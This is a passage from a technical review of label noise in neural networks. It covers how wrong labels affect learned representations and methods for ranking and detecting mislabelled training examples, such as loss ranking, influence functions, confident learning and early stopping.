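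Umar and colleagues applied this to the networks described earlier, which have a single hidden layer for MNIST and several convolutional layers for CIFAR-10. They compared hidden layers learned from clean labels with those learned from partly redrawn labels, using 2,000 test images. In small networks, the layers learned from noisy labels were slightly more informative. Once the networks had more parameters than training examples, the layers learned from clean labels were more informative. As the networks grew wider still, the imbalance in both directions fell toward zero, so the two kinds of layer became almost interchangeable.

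Most of the damage was in the final step, between the last hidden layer and the ten class scores. With clean labels, the last hidden layer predicted the scores almost perfectly by this measure. With noisy labels it did not, even in very wide networks, and networks with a larger gap also had a higher test loss. In the convolutional network, the loss of information appeared only in this final step.

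On MNIST, wide layers trained on clean labels were no more informative than untrained ones, so label noise may have done little damage because training itself changed little. These results therefore do not show that wide networks learn good features regardless of the labels. Both networks are also simple by current standards.

### A trace of noise in the training images

Wrong labels can change a network's hidden layers before the network starts to reproduce those labels. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels*, Sun, Mo and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 for a fixed set of 4,000 CIFAR-10 training images, after redrawing 25 or 50 percent of the labels. They treated each image's activations as a point and compared equal-sized groups of correctly and wrongly labelled images.

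Their measure, persistence, describes the shape of such a cloud of points. Every pair of points closer than some distance is joined. As that distance increases, loops of joined points appear and later fill in. Persistence is the total, over all loops, of how much the distance increases between a loop appearing and filling in.

At epoch 10 the two groups did not differ detectably. At epoch 50, persistence was higher for the mislabelled images, by a factor of 1.29 when 25 percent of labels were redrawn and 1.37 when 50 percent were. The difference remained after the researchers corrected for the overall size of the cloud. Yet at that point the network gave only 7 to 11 percent of the mislabelled images their wrong label and 71 to 79 percent their original one, so comparing predictions with labels would have shown little memorisation.

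Umar and colleagues measured test images, which have no wrong labels for the network to fit, so a representation can look unharmed there even after mislabelled training images have moved. The loops may not cause the difference. When Sun and colleagues compared each group with random points that had the same average position and spread within each class, the extra persistence was about the same for both groups. A change in how the points spread out could account for the result. The measure describes groups of images and cannot identify a single wrong label. It also behaved differently on other datasets.

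### What random labels teach a network

A network trained on entirely random labels still learns about its inputs. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, proved under simplified conditions that the first layer's weights line up with the directions in which the data vary most. They saw the same alignment in networks trained on CIFAR-10, and it often made later training on new images faster. Drawing fresh random weights with the same alignment sped up a simple network's training just as much, so the gain came from the statistics of the images.

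In the later layers of some networks, many neurons stopped responding to most images as soon as training moved to new data, which left less of the network available for the new task. The effect was smaller in wider networks. In the main example, a network trained first on 20,000 randomly labelled images and then on 25,000 other images with real labels had lower final test accuracy than one trained only on the real labels, even when it trained faster.

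Two later results on random labels seem to disagree. Ketha and Ramaswamy built their probe with the correct labels for the whole training set and applied it to a network trained only on random MNIST labels. The probe scored 95 percent, while the network itself was at chance. Umar and colleagues trained classifiers with correct labels on three kinds of MNIST features. Features learned from random labels always gave lower accuracy than untrained features, although the gap shrank in larger networks.

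Both can be right, because MNIST is easy enough that a probe can score well even on a network with random weights. A probe score of 95 percent shows that the features are usable, but telling whether training improved or damaged them requires a comparison with the untrained network. On harder data, the features may retain little usable information. The same kind of probe scored 4 percent on a network trained on random CIFAR-100 labels, where guessing scores 1 percent.

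### Reading the probe's result

For a model with poor clean accuracy, comparing the probes on the trained and untrained networks gives three cases.

| Probe on the trained network | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Well above the untrained network | The useful features survive, and most of the fault is in the last layer |
| About the same | Training added nothing that the probe can read |
| Below the untrained network | Training damaged the features |

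With 1,000 test examples, a difference of less than about four percentage points could be due to chance. Several untrained copies with different random weights give a steadier baseline.

A model that memorised wrong labels at a noise rate below the threshold often belongs in the first row. A model trained on random labels, or under uniform noise at or past the threshold, may well belong in the second or third. But under pair-flip noise past its threshold, the labels still separate the classes, so the representation may be nearly as good as one learned from clean labels. Many methods for finding wrong labels compare examples by their representations, so the same result indicates whether those comparisons are meaningful.

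### Inputs from no known class

A probe tests only inputs from known classes. In use, a classifier may also receive inputs that belong to none of its classes, and its confidence should then be low. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested this on networks trained with methods designed for noisy labels. They measured the probability that a random image from outside the known classes gets a lower familiarity score than a random image from a known class. Guessing would give 50 percent. The results below are for four of the methods on CIFAR-100 with 50 percent uniform noise.

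| Training method | Accuracy on known classes | Detecting similar unfamiliar images | Detecting very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 74.6% | 47.8% | 56.6% |
| PSSCL | 77.0% | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| UNICON | 77.6% | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| ProMix | 79.3% | 76.1% | 63.9% |

RRL's accuracy is less than five points below that of ProMix, the most accurate method, but RRL does no better than guessing at detecting images from outside its training data that resemble it. ProMix is poor at detecting images that look nothing like its training data, such as house numbers and textures.

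The confusion comes mostly from inputs that the model misclassifies with low confidence, because it treats them much like unfamiliar inputs. For DivideMix, the chance of telling misclassified inputs from unfamiliar ones fell from about 71 percent after training on clean labels to about 50 percent after training on noisy ones, although the network trained on noisy labels made fewer mistakes. Mao and colleagues ran each setting only once, and their results with real labelling errors are mixed. On Food-101N, RRL was best at both classifying images and detecting unfamiliar ones. On Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs, ProMix was the most accurate at 84.1 percent, but UNICON, at 71.7 percent, was better at detecting unfamiliar images.

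Anyone who plans to reject uncertain inputs should collect a few hundred images from outside the known classes and compare the model's scores on them with its scores on the known-class images it misclassifies. Comparing them with all known-class images can hide the overlap in scores, because the model is confident about most of those images.

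## Using the trained model to find wrong labels, before and after collapse

Checking every label by hand is slow, so people often use the trained model to decide which labels to check first. Most methods score each example and send the most suspicious ones to a person. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, call the score a trust score if it ranks the given labels by how probable they are for their inputs. They warn that these methods may fail when there is too much noise for the model to find regularities in the data. Memorisation and systematic errors can also ruin the ranking, even in a model that has learned a great deal.

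### Ranking by training loss

The simplest score is the loss on the given label,

loss = −ln p(given label),

and the person checks the examples with the highest loss first. Suppose a ten-class model is given a clear photograph of a cat, whose label is either "cat" or, wrongly, "dog".

| State of the model | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" | Loss if labelled "cat" | Loss if labelled "dog" |
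|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the true classes | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 3.91 |
| Guesses uniformly | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Has learned that 60% of cats are labelled "dog" | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Has memorised this photograph's label | 0.98 if labelled "cat" | 0.98 if labelled "dog" | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A wrong label has a higher loss than a correct one only when the model predicts the true class. A model that guesses gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, so every example has a loss of ln K, whether its label is right or wrong. That is 0.69 for two classes, 2.30 for ten and 4.61 for a hundred. Real losses vary a little around this value, but their order is unrelated to which labels are wrong.

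A collapsed model trained on unbalanced labels produces a more misleading list. If it has learned only how common each given label is, an example's loss depends only on the frequency of its label. In a dataset with 4 percent of its emails labelled "spam", each of those emails has a loss of 3.2 and every other email has a loss of 0.04. The list then starts with all the emails labelled "spam", as if the model had detected errors in their labels.

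The spam filter described earlier shows how ranking emails by loss can put correct labels above wrong ones. Of 1,000 spam messages, 600 have the wrong label "legitimate" and 400 have the correct label "spam". An ideal learner gives "spam" a probability of 0.4 for every spam message, so the wrongly labelled ones have a loss of 0.51 and the correctly labelled ones have a loss of 0.92. Legitimate messages have a loss of zero. Someone who inspects the 400 emails with the highest loss finds no errors, and someone who deletes them without looking removes every message labelled "spam".

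Even with a good model, a correctly labelled but rare example can have a high loss. George and colleagues note that where data are scarce, it is hard to tell a mislabelled example from a useful exception. State-of-the-art classifiers get their last few points of accuracy from such exceptions, so removing them can reduce accuracy.

### Influence functions

Koh and Liang proposed in 2017 that influence functions, an older tool from statistics, could trace a neural network's predictions back to its training examples. The influence of training example i on the loss for a test example t is

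I(i, t) = −gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here gᵢ and gₜ are the gradients of the loss on training example i and test example t, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives describing how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. The product H⁻¹gᵢ estimates how far the parameters would move if example i counted for slightly more, and multiplying by gₜ gives the effect on the test loss. A positive value means that giving the training example more weight would raise the test loss.

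To find wrong labels, one can add up each training example's influence on a set of validation examples and inspect the most harmful training examples. The test in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) assumes that correctly labelled examples lower the loss on a clean validation set and mislabelled ones raise it. Without a clean set, one can use self-influence, gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, which estimates how much the loss on an example would rise if the model were trained without it. Mislabelled examples tend to have high self-influence because similar examples do not share their labels.

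Both versions assume that the parameters are near a minimum of the training loss. They also need gradients that differ between right and wrong labels, and this difference shrinks once the model has memorised its labels.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, flipped 20 percent of the labels of one class, a moderate amount of noise, first in MNIST and then in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. On CheXpert, the mislabelled images consistently had higher influence scores.

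### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, break down a prediction into contributions from the training examples. They require the last layer to have trained with a penalty of λ times the sum of its squared weights. When training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, the class scores for a test input t are

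scores(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ fᵢᵀfₜ, with αᵢ = −(1/2λn) · ∂Lᵢ/∂(scores of i),

where f is the last hidden layer's output, Lᵢ is the loss on example i, and n is the number of training examples. A training example matters if it resembles the test input and has a large α. To look for wrong labels, one inspects the examples whose α for their own given label is largest in size.

For cross-entropy, that α equals (1 − p(given label))/(2λn). Both α and the loss increase as the probability of the given label falls, so they rank the examples in the same order. Representer points therefore fail whenever ranking by loss does.

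Yeh and colleagues tested representer points on CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and horses with 40 percent of the labels flipped. A simple linear classifier trained on these labels had an accuracy of only 55 percent. They simulated a person checking images in the order given by each score and correcting the wrong labels, then retrained the model. Over five random splits, representer points found about as many wrong labels as influence functions and led to the highest accuracy after retraining. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, notes that representer points use only the final layer's representation, while influence functions use the whole model.

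Yeh and colleagues also offer a version for models trained without the penalty. It refits the last layer to reproduce the original model's outputs instead of the labels. The α values then measure how much the refitted outputs differ from the original ones, and the given label no longer appears in the formula. This version is useful for explaining predictions, but there is no obvious reason it should find wrong labels.

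### Confident learning

Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used to find the benchmark errors reported earlier, compares each probability with a threshold for its class. The threshold for class k is

tₖ = the average of p(k) over the examples with given label k.

The method counts an example as a confident member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If it reaches the thresholds of several classes, the method picks the most probable of them. An example whose confident class differs from its given label is a suspected error, and counting these examples for each pair of given label and confident class gives an estimate of which classes are mislabeled as which. The probabilities normally come from models that did not train on the example, usually by splitting the data into several parts and, for each part, training a model on the others.

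The thresholds can help when one class has passed its noise threshold. In the spam example, the emails labelled "spam" all have a spam probability of 0.4, so the threshold for "spam" is 0.4. The threshold for "legitimate" is 0.975, the average over 9,000 emails at 1.0 and 600 at 0.6. A spam message labelled "legitimate" reaches the "spam" threshold but not the "legitimate" one, so the method marks its label as wrong, even though the filter classifies the message as legitimate. In practice the spam probabilities would vary around 0.4, and only some of the 600 mislabelled messages would reach the "spam" threshold.

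Confident learning can't recover information that the model never learned. If the model's probabilities vary only by chance, so do the confident classes, and its estimate of the noise rate is inflated, like any estimate from a model that scores close to chance.

### Votes among nearest neighbours

A neighbour vote uses the representation instead of the predictions. It finds the k training examples with the most similar hidden outputs and computes

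score = the share of those k neighbours with a different given label.

This assumes that examples of the same true class lie close together, which the probes described earlier can test, and that enough of the neighbours have the right label. If the representation contains no information about the class, the neighbours are effectively random examples. With ten balanced classes, about 90 percent of them then have a different label from the example, whether or not the example's label is right.

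The rule for deciding from the vote which labels are wrong also matters. Li and colleagues counted an example's label as wrong when most of the example's ten nearest neighbours had a different label. With a network trained for only two epochs on CIFAR-10, where uniform noise had made 58.4 percent of the labels wrong, this rule marked 84.9 percent of them all as wrong.

A simple calculation gives almost the same figure. If all the neighbours have the same true class, each neighbour of a correctly labelled image shares its label with probability 0.416, so at least six of the ten disagree with it 59 percent of the time. Adding those false alarms to the 58.4 percent of images with wrong labels gives 83 percent. Comparing an image's label with the most common label among its neighbours would avoid most of these false alarms, because the right label is still the most common one.

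### Loss and influence on three time-series datasets

Mercier and colleagues compared three of these scores on time series. The anomaly dataset has 45,000 training sequences of simulated pressure, temperature and torque readings, some with a sudden spike or dip. The character dataset has 1,383 recordings of pen movements for 20 written characters. FordB, a public two-class dataset, has 2,520 training signals. The researchers made 10, 25 or 50 percent of the labels wrong, trained a network, and counted how many of the wrong labels a person would find by inspecting the top 10, 25 or 50 percent of each ranking.

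How many wrong labels anyone can find depends on how much they inspect. If a share b of the examples is inspected and a share η is wrong, a perfect ranking finds

b/η of the wrong labels when b is below η, and all of them otherwise.

Inspecting a tenth of a dataset can find at most 40 percent of the wrong labels when a quarter of the labels are wrong, and at most 20 percent when half are. On the character dataset with half the labels wrong, inspecting the tenth with the highest loss found 19.97 percent of them, almost the maximum possible.

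The table gives results when the inspected share equals the wrong share, so the highest possible score is always 100 percent. For influence and representer points, it gives the best of the variants that Mercier and colleagues tried. This makes both methods look better than they would in practice, because someone without the true labels would not know which variant to choose.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Model accuracy | Found by loss | Found by influence | Found by representer points |
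|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly, 2 classes | 10% | 98.5% | 94.1% | 84.4% | 11.7% |
| | 25% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 90.0% | 25.4% |
| | 50% | 17.0% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 50.1% |
| Characters, 20 classes | 10% | 94.8% | 87.7% | 81.2% | 38.4% |
| | 25% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 70.7% | 26.7% |
| | 50% | 88.4% | 95.8% | 91.2% | 56.0% |
| FordB, 2 classes | 10% | 66.6% | 70.9% | 45.7% | 9.4% |
| | 25% | 59.8% | 75.3% | 58.2% | 22.6% |
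| | 50% | 49.8% | 51.3% | 51.4% | 50.1% |

Ranking by loss was the best method in all seven cases where the model had learned something. It also took almost no time, while influence functions were extremely slow, especially with 20 classes. On the character dataset, ranking by loss worked as well with half the labels wrong as with a quarter wrong, because the model still classified 88 percent of new recordings correctly.

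The FordB model trained with a quarter of its labels wrong classified only 59.8 percent of the test signals correctly, but 96 percent of the labels in the tenth of the training signals with the highest loss were wrong. It must have classified the training signals much more accurately than the test signals. A poor test score is therefore a reason to check a loss ranking by hand, but it doesn't prove that the ranking is useless.

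Representer points did little better than random inspection in most cases. Mercier and colleagues describe passing the model's outputs, before they are converted to probabilities, to a solver with its own loss. This sounds like the version by Yeh and colleagues that doesn't use the given labels, which would explain the result, although Mercier and colleagues do not say so. At least one other figure in their table looks wrong. Random inspection of a quarter of the anomaly data is listed as finding 13 percent of 11,250 wrong labels, but it should have found very nearly 25 percent.

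Mercier and colleagues also combined the rankings. On the character dataset with 10 percent noise, adding an influence score to the loss raised the share of wrong labels found from 87.7 to 89.9 percent, or three more out of 138. Some errors that the loss misses reveal gaps in what the model has learned. For example, one sequence with a small spike was an anomaly mislabelled "normal". The model apparently did not recognise the spike as an anomaly, so the wrong label did not produce a high loss.

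### Why influence seemed to survive collapse

Two models in the experiment had collapsed. On the anomaly data with half the labels wrong, ranking examples by loss found only 16.9 percent of the wrong labels, while one influence ranking found 83.1 percent. Mercier and colleagues conclude that influence functions do not depend strongly on whether the model has learned the task. The same table and remark appear in Mercier's doctoral thesis, *TimeFrame* (2023).

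A simpler explanation is that the ranking merely put all the sequences with one given label ahead of all those with the other, and that the true classes were split about 83 to 17. The share of wrong labels among the inspected sequences would then stay constant, and it was about 83 percent whether the person inspected 10, 25 or 50 percent of the data. A useful ranking has its surest cases at the top, so that share should fall as inspection continues.

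The dataset does have that split. In *TSViz*, Siddiqui, Mercier and colleagues (2018) built the dataset by adding anomalies at random to the temperature and torque signals. *TSXplain*, by Munir, Siddiqui and colleagues, reports that 7,505 of the 45,000 training sequences (16.7 percent) are anomalous. Flipping half of all the labels at random gives roughly these numbers.

| True class | Given label "normal" | Given label "anomaly" |
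|---|---|---|
| Normal (37,495) | 18,748 | 18,747 wrong |
| Anomaly (7,505) | 3,753 wrong | 3,752 |
| Share of labels that are wrong | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Of the sequences labelled "anomaly", 83.3 percent are mislabelled. Inspecting a tenth of the data by checking only these sequences means checking 4,500, of which about 3,750 are mislabelled. That is 16.7 percent of the 22,500 wrong labels. The other figures are calculated the same way.

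| Share inspected | Predicted, "anomaly" labels first | Reported for influence | Predicted, "normal" labels first | Reported for loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 50% | 83.3% | 83.1% | 16.7% | 16.9% |

The influence formula helps explain this. Once a model's output no longer depends on the input, the main parameter that still affects the output is the constant term. If the model gives "anomaly" the probability p for every sequence, the gradient with respect to that term is p − 1 for a sequence labelled "anomaly" and p for one labelled "normal". The rest of the formula is the same for all sequences, so influence takes only two values, one for each given label.

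The loss also sorted the sequences by label, but in the opposite order. The collapsed model scored 16.97 percent on the test set, where always answering "anomaly" scores 16.96 percent because 1,696 of the 10,000 sequences are anomalies. A model that always answers "anomaly" has a higher loss on sequences labelled "normal", so the sequences with the more reliable label come first in the list. After the flips, the given labels were split almost evenly, so the model could as easily have collapsed to "normal". Ranking by loss would then have found about 83 percent of the wrong labels and appeared to work very well.

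This explanation is an inference, because Mercier and colleagues do not report which given labels came first. There is also a general reason to doubt their conclusion. When half of all two-class labels are flipped at random, the given label carries no information about the true class. Swapping every label would give an equally likely dataset in which every right label becomes wrong and every wrong label becomes right. A method that has only the inputs and the given labels, and treats both classes alike, therefore cannot beat chance on average at finding the wrong labels. Knowing that anomalies are rare helps, but that knowledge is enough to distrust the "anomaly" labels without training a model.

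The other collapsed model, on FordB, supports this reading. The top half of the best influence ranking contained 51.4 percent of the wrong labels, no better than chance. The top tenth contained 14.2 percent, and the top tenth ranked by loss contained 13.6 percent, compared with 10 percent by chance. But the tenth at the other end of the influence ranking contained only 5.3 percent. The collapsed model's outputs probably still varied slightly with the input, in a way that happened to line up with the true class. Because the labels carried no information, nothing in the data could show which end of the ranking to inspect.

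Even for models that had learned, choosing which end of the influence ranking to inspect first was a problem. For the anomaly data with 10 percent noise, starting with the examples that had the highest class-by-class influence scores found 83 percent of the wrong labels, while starting with the lowest found 14 percent. For the character data with 50 percent noise, starting with the lowest scores found 91 percent and starting with the highest found 9 percent.

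### After the model has memorised its labels

A model that has memorised its labels gives wrong labels a small loss too, even if it has learned the classes well. Li and colleagues tested how well wrong labels can still be found, using image models that had first trained on ImageNet and then trained for 40 epochs on noisy labels. By then the models reproduced 99 to 100 percent of the wrong labels. The test used the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, the loss, the size of the gradient and self-influence all had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.76.

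They propose a test that still works at this stage. For cross-entropy, the gradient on one example is the product of two parts: the factor 1 − p(given label), which memorisation drives to zero, and a pattern that shows which weights the example would change. The test keeps only the pattern:

1. Take the absolute value of each entry in the example's gradient and divide by their sum, so that the overall size cancels.
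2. Average these patterns over all the examples with each given label.
3. Find the other class whose average pattern is most similar to the example's.
4. Recompute the example's pattern as if it had that class as its label, and mark the given label as wrong if the new pattern fits its class better than the old one fitted the given class.

A cat labelled "dog" has a pattern that matches neither class well. Relabelling it "cat" makes the pattern match those of the other cats. This approach had an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 on the same CIFAR-10 labels. The table gives the share of labels that three methods marked as wrong in one kind of network.

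| Method | 39.4% wrong, epoch 2 | 39.4% wrong, epoch 40 | 58.4% wrong, epoch 2 | 58.4% wrong, epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction differs from the label | 39.5% | 0.6% | 61.0% | 1.9% |
| Vote of ten nearest neighbours | 45.0% | 9.0% | 84.9% | 25.0% |
| Label-swap test | 38.8% | 28.9% | 59.2% | 54.8% |

Comparing predictions with labels after two epochs gives a good estimate. Memorisation ruins that comparison, and it also weakens the neighbour vote by moving a mislabelled image's representation towards the class of its wrong label.

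Li and colleagues also compared their label-swap test with confident learning. The label-swap test took 14 seconds, while confident learning needed four more training runs and took about 23 minutes. Confident learning had a slightly higher AUC (0.969 against 0.958), and the number of labels it marked was closer to the number actually wrong (about 93 percent of it, against 74 percent for the label-swap test). But 94 percent of the labels marked by the label-swap test were wrong, against 85 percent for confident learning. So confident learning seems better for estimating how many labels are wrong, and the label-swap test is better for choosing which ones to correct.

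The label-swap test relies on class averages computed from the given labels. If most dogs had the label "fox", the average pattern for "fox" would come partly from dogs, and the test would probably leave those labels unchanged. All of these models had also learned their task, so the results do not show whether the test works on a collapsed model.

### Detection benchmarks at high noise

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, 2025) compared more than 20 detection methods on images and tables of numbers. For each dataset, they had each method flag as many examples as there were wrong labels, then measured the share of wrong labels it missed. A perfect method misses none, and random selection misses a share of 1 − η on average.

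Their best all-round method averages the model's probabilities over every epoch of training and then computes the logit margin. The margin is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the given label, where scores are the model's outputs before they are turned into probabilities. A positive margin means that another class scores higher than the given label. For confident learning, the table shows the variant that, for each given label, estimates how many examples are mislabeled and picks that many with the lowest probability for that label.

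| Data | Wrong labels | Missed by loss, last epoch | Missed by averaged margin | Missed by confident learning | Missed by random inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 20% | 9.0% | 7.2% | 9.3% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 50% | 8.5% | 5.7% | 9.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, pair-flip | 20% | 13.3% | 6.1% | 33.1% | 80% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 50% | 9.6% | 8.8% | 10.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100, pair-flip | 20% | 49.3% | 17.7% | 63.1% | 80% |
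| CIFAR-10, human labels | 9% | 33.9% | 23.4% | 37.4% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, human labels | 40% | 15.8% | 12.6% | 16.5% | 60% |
| Clothing1M, web labels | 38% | 32.3% | 28.4% | 38.4% | 62% |
| Food-101N, web labels | 19% | 43.8% | 35.1% | 44.7% | 81% |

The share of wrong labels missed can fall as noise rises, partly because more examples are inspected. With 50 percent uniform noise, every method in the table still found about nine in ten wrong labels, because that rate is far below the collapse threshold for 10 or 100 classes. The pattern of the errors mattered more than the rate. With 100 classes, ranking by loss missed 49 percent of the wrong labels under 20 percent pair-flip noise, but only 10 percent under 50 percent uniform noise.

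A small example suggests why the margin does better under pair-flip noise. Suppose a clear photograph has the wrong label, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.20 and the true class 0.80. A blurry photograph has the right label, and the model gives that label 0.15 and no other class more than 0.05. The loss is 1.61 for the clear photograph and 1.90 for the blurry one, so ranking by loss wrongly treats the blurry photograph as more likely to be mislabeled. The margin is ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 for the clear photograph and ln(0.05/0.15) = −1.10 for the blurry one, so ranking by margin puts the mislabeled photograph first.

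Averaging over training reduces the effect of memorisation. On a table of human activity measurements with 20 percent uniform label noise, the loss at the last epoch missed 33.9 percent of the wrong labels, while the averaged margin missed 8.3 percent. Another way to avoid memorisation is to use predictions from models that were not trained on the example, but this gave mixed results. It reduced the share missed by the last-epoch margin from 31.8 to 25.7 percent on the activity data, but raised it from 0.6 to 19.0 percent on a set of motor measurements. Each of these models trains on less data, which may explain the increase.

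*Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports a strong and statistically significant correlation, across datasets, between a model's initial accuracy and how well methods that use the model detect label errors. This fits the results of Mercier and colleagues, but the correlation could also arise because both classification and label error detection are easier on some datasets.

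None of the image tests by Pickler and colleagues goes past the noise threshold, so their rankings of methods apply to models that have learned. The top-ranked method may do no better than the others after collapse.

### Attribution maps do not reveal wrong labels

An attribution map shows which parts of an input a prediction depends on, often as a heat map over an image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested whether mislabelled images produce strange maps, using a network that separates birds from dogs. They flipped 10 percent of the training labels, which left the test accuracy at 88 percent, and compared the map for each mislabelled image with the map from a model trained on the same image with its correct label.

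The maps looked alike for every method tested, with visual similarity scores from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. This makes sense, because a map shows which parts of the picture the model used as evidence. A network that decides whether a picture shows a dog or a bird probably relies on the animal in either case, and the label affects the map only by changing the weights.

Adebayo and colleagues also showed 54 people the predictions and maps of models that classify dog breeds, and asked whether the models were ready for sale. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2 out of 5, but most based their decision on its wrong predictions rather than on the maps.

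### Checks to run before trusting a ranking

The first step is to check whether the model has collapsed, using the tests described earlier, and whether it reproduces nearly all of its given labels. If it has memorised them, an earlier saved version of the model, or scores averaged over training, will usually give a better ranking than the final model. Plotting the losses also helps. A narrow cluster around ln K suggests that the model is guessing, and two or more narrow clusters that match the given labels suggest that the ranking reflects little besides those labels.

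The next step is to count the given labels among the most suspicious examples. Some imbalance is normal, because some labels are less reliable than others. But if almost all the suspicious examples have the same label, it helps to compare the ranking with a simple sort by given label, and then to relabel examples from the top and bottom of the ranking within each given label. If the explanation above is right, 83 percent of the "anomaly" labels in the anomaly data would have been wrong at both the top and the bottom, so the score would have added nothing to the given label.

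A small blind test shows whether the ranking is worth following. Someone relabels 50 examples from the top of the list and 50 chosen at random, mixed together, without seeing the given labels or knowing which group each example came from. If 20 percent of labels are wrong, a ranking no better than chance would have about 10 errors in its top 50, and 16 or more only about 3 percent of the time. Relabeling another 50 from the bottom shows whether the ranking is reversed, as it would be for the spam filter.

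You can estimate how many wrong labels a method misses by changing some trusted labels, retraining the model and checking where the method ranks the changed examples. These examples should include the same number from each true class. If they were drawn from the anomaly data in proportion to class size, most would be normal sequences relabelled "anomaly", and a ranking that only sorted by label would seem to find them.

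Tests that use deliberately changed labels should also include changes to similar classes, since random changes are much easier to find. With 1,000 classes, Li and colleagues recovered 97 percent of the labels they had changed to a random species but only 49 percent of those they had changed to a related one.

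## Choosing what to do with a collapsed or memorising model

The right remedy depends on why the model fails, and a remedy for one problem can make another worse. The tests in the earlier sections distinguish four cases.

| What the tests show | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy peaked early and then fell | The model memorised wrong labels | Stop training earlier |
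| Accuracy was always poor, but the true class is still the most common label | Too little usable data, or weak features | More data, or features learned without these labels |
| A wrong label is the most common one for some class | That class is past its threshold | A small set of trusted labels |
| The given labels are unrelated to the true classes | The labels carry no information | New labels |

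### Stopping before the model memorises

Early stopping selects the model from its best epoch. Finding that epoch normally requires a clean validation set, but Toner and Storkey found that a noisy one is usually good enough. Their method sets aside part of the noisy data, measures accuracy on it after each epoch, stops training when ten epochs pass without improvement, and returns to the best model so far.

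When label noise is uniform and below the threshold, the earlier formula implies that accuracy on noisy labels and accuracy on clean labels rise together, so with a large validation set both peak at the same epoch. Toner and Storkey prove that no other kind of noise guarantees this for every dataset and every set of models.

*Robust Loss Functions for Machine Learning in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (Toner, 2025) shows that two equally accurate models can score differently on noisy labels. Suppose inputs of one class get the right label 60 percent of the time, a second label 35 percent of the time and a third 5 percent, and two models each classify 60 percent of these inputs correctly. If the first model picks the second label whenever it is wrong, its accuracy on the noisy labels is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35, or 50 percent. If the other model picks the third label whenever it is wrong, it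 scores 38 percent. By the same calculation, a model that is right only 20 percent of the time and otherwise picks the second label scores 40 percent, so it would rank above the model that scored 38 percent, which is right 60 percent of the time.

Neural networks seem to avoid this because their errors towards the different wrong classes fall and rise together. Toner proves that if these errors all reach their minimum at the same epoch, the epoch that is best on noisy labels is also best on clean ones. In a test on three MNIST digits with class-dependent noise, the minimums came at epochs 5 and 6. It is still unknown why networks behave this way.

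Toner and Storkey tested six loss functions on each of ten noisy datasets. Using accuracy on noisy labels to decide when to stop training matched using accuracy on clean labels, within the variation between runs, in 93 percent of the 60 settings, and it beat training to the end in 75 percent. On MNIST with uniform noise and cross-entropy, the stopped network scored 88.4 percent and the fully trained one 34.2 percent.

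On CIFAR-10 with class-dependent noise, training to the end gave better results than early stopping for all six losses. This was true even when stopping was based on clean accuracy, so noisy validation labels did not cause the difference. Waiting ten epochs for an improvement before stopping was probably too short. At low noise rates, accuracy can fall and then climb to a second, higher peak, and *Instance-dependent Early Stopping* (2025) reports that CIFAR-100 with 10 percent noise needed longer training than conventional early stopping allows. Before settling on a short wait, it is worth training one model far past its first peak to check for a second.

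The method has three other weak points:

- It can fail for models other than networks. When Toner and Storkey used noisy accuracy to choose the depth of a decision tree under 42 percent pair-flip noise, the chosen tree's clean accuracy was 18 percent below the best available.
- It fails past the threshold, where noisy accuracy rewards the wrong answer.
- It needs a large validation set, because noise shrinks the differences between epochs. With two classes and 40 percent noise, a five-point gap in clean accuracy shows up as one point, while the standard error on 1,000 validation examples is about 1.6 points.

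Holding out training data for validation also lowers accuracy. In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) trained on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent uniform noise and reached 80.3 percent accuracy when they held out 5 percent of the data and 77.4 percent when they held out 30 percent. Their alternative, Label Wave, needs no validation set. It counts the training examples whose predicted class changed since the previous epoch. The count falls while the network learns the common pattern and rises when it starts to fit wrong labels, so training stops at the first minimum of the count's moving average. Label Wave reached 81.6 percent.

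Neither rule can do better than the best epoch of the run. In tests by Yuan and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 80 percent feature-dependent noise, the best epoch reached only 20.6 percent accuracy, so memorisation was not the problem there.

### Ignoring the noise, with features from elsewhere

If the true class is still the most common label but the model never learned it, you can use the sample-size law to estimate how much more data might be enough. It often takes less effort to use features from a model that wasn't trained on these labels.

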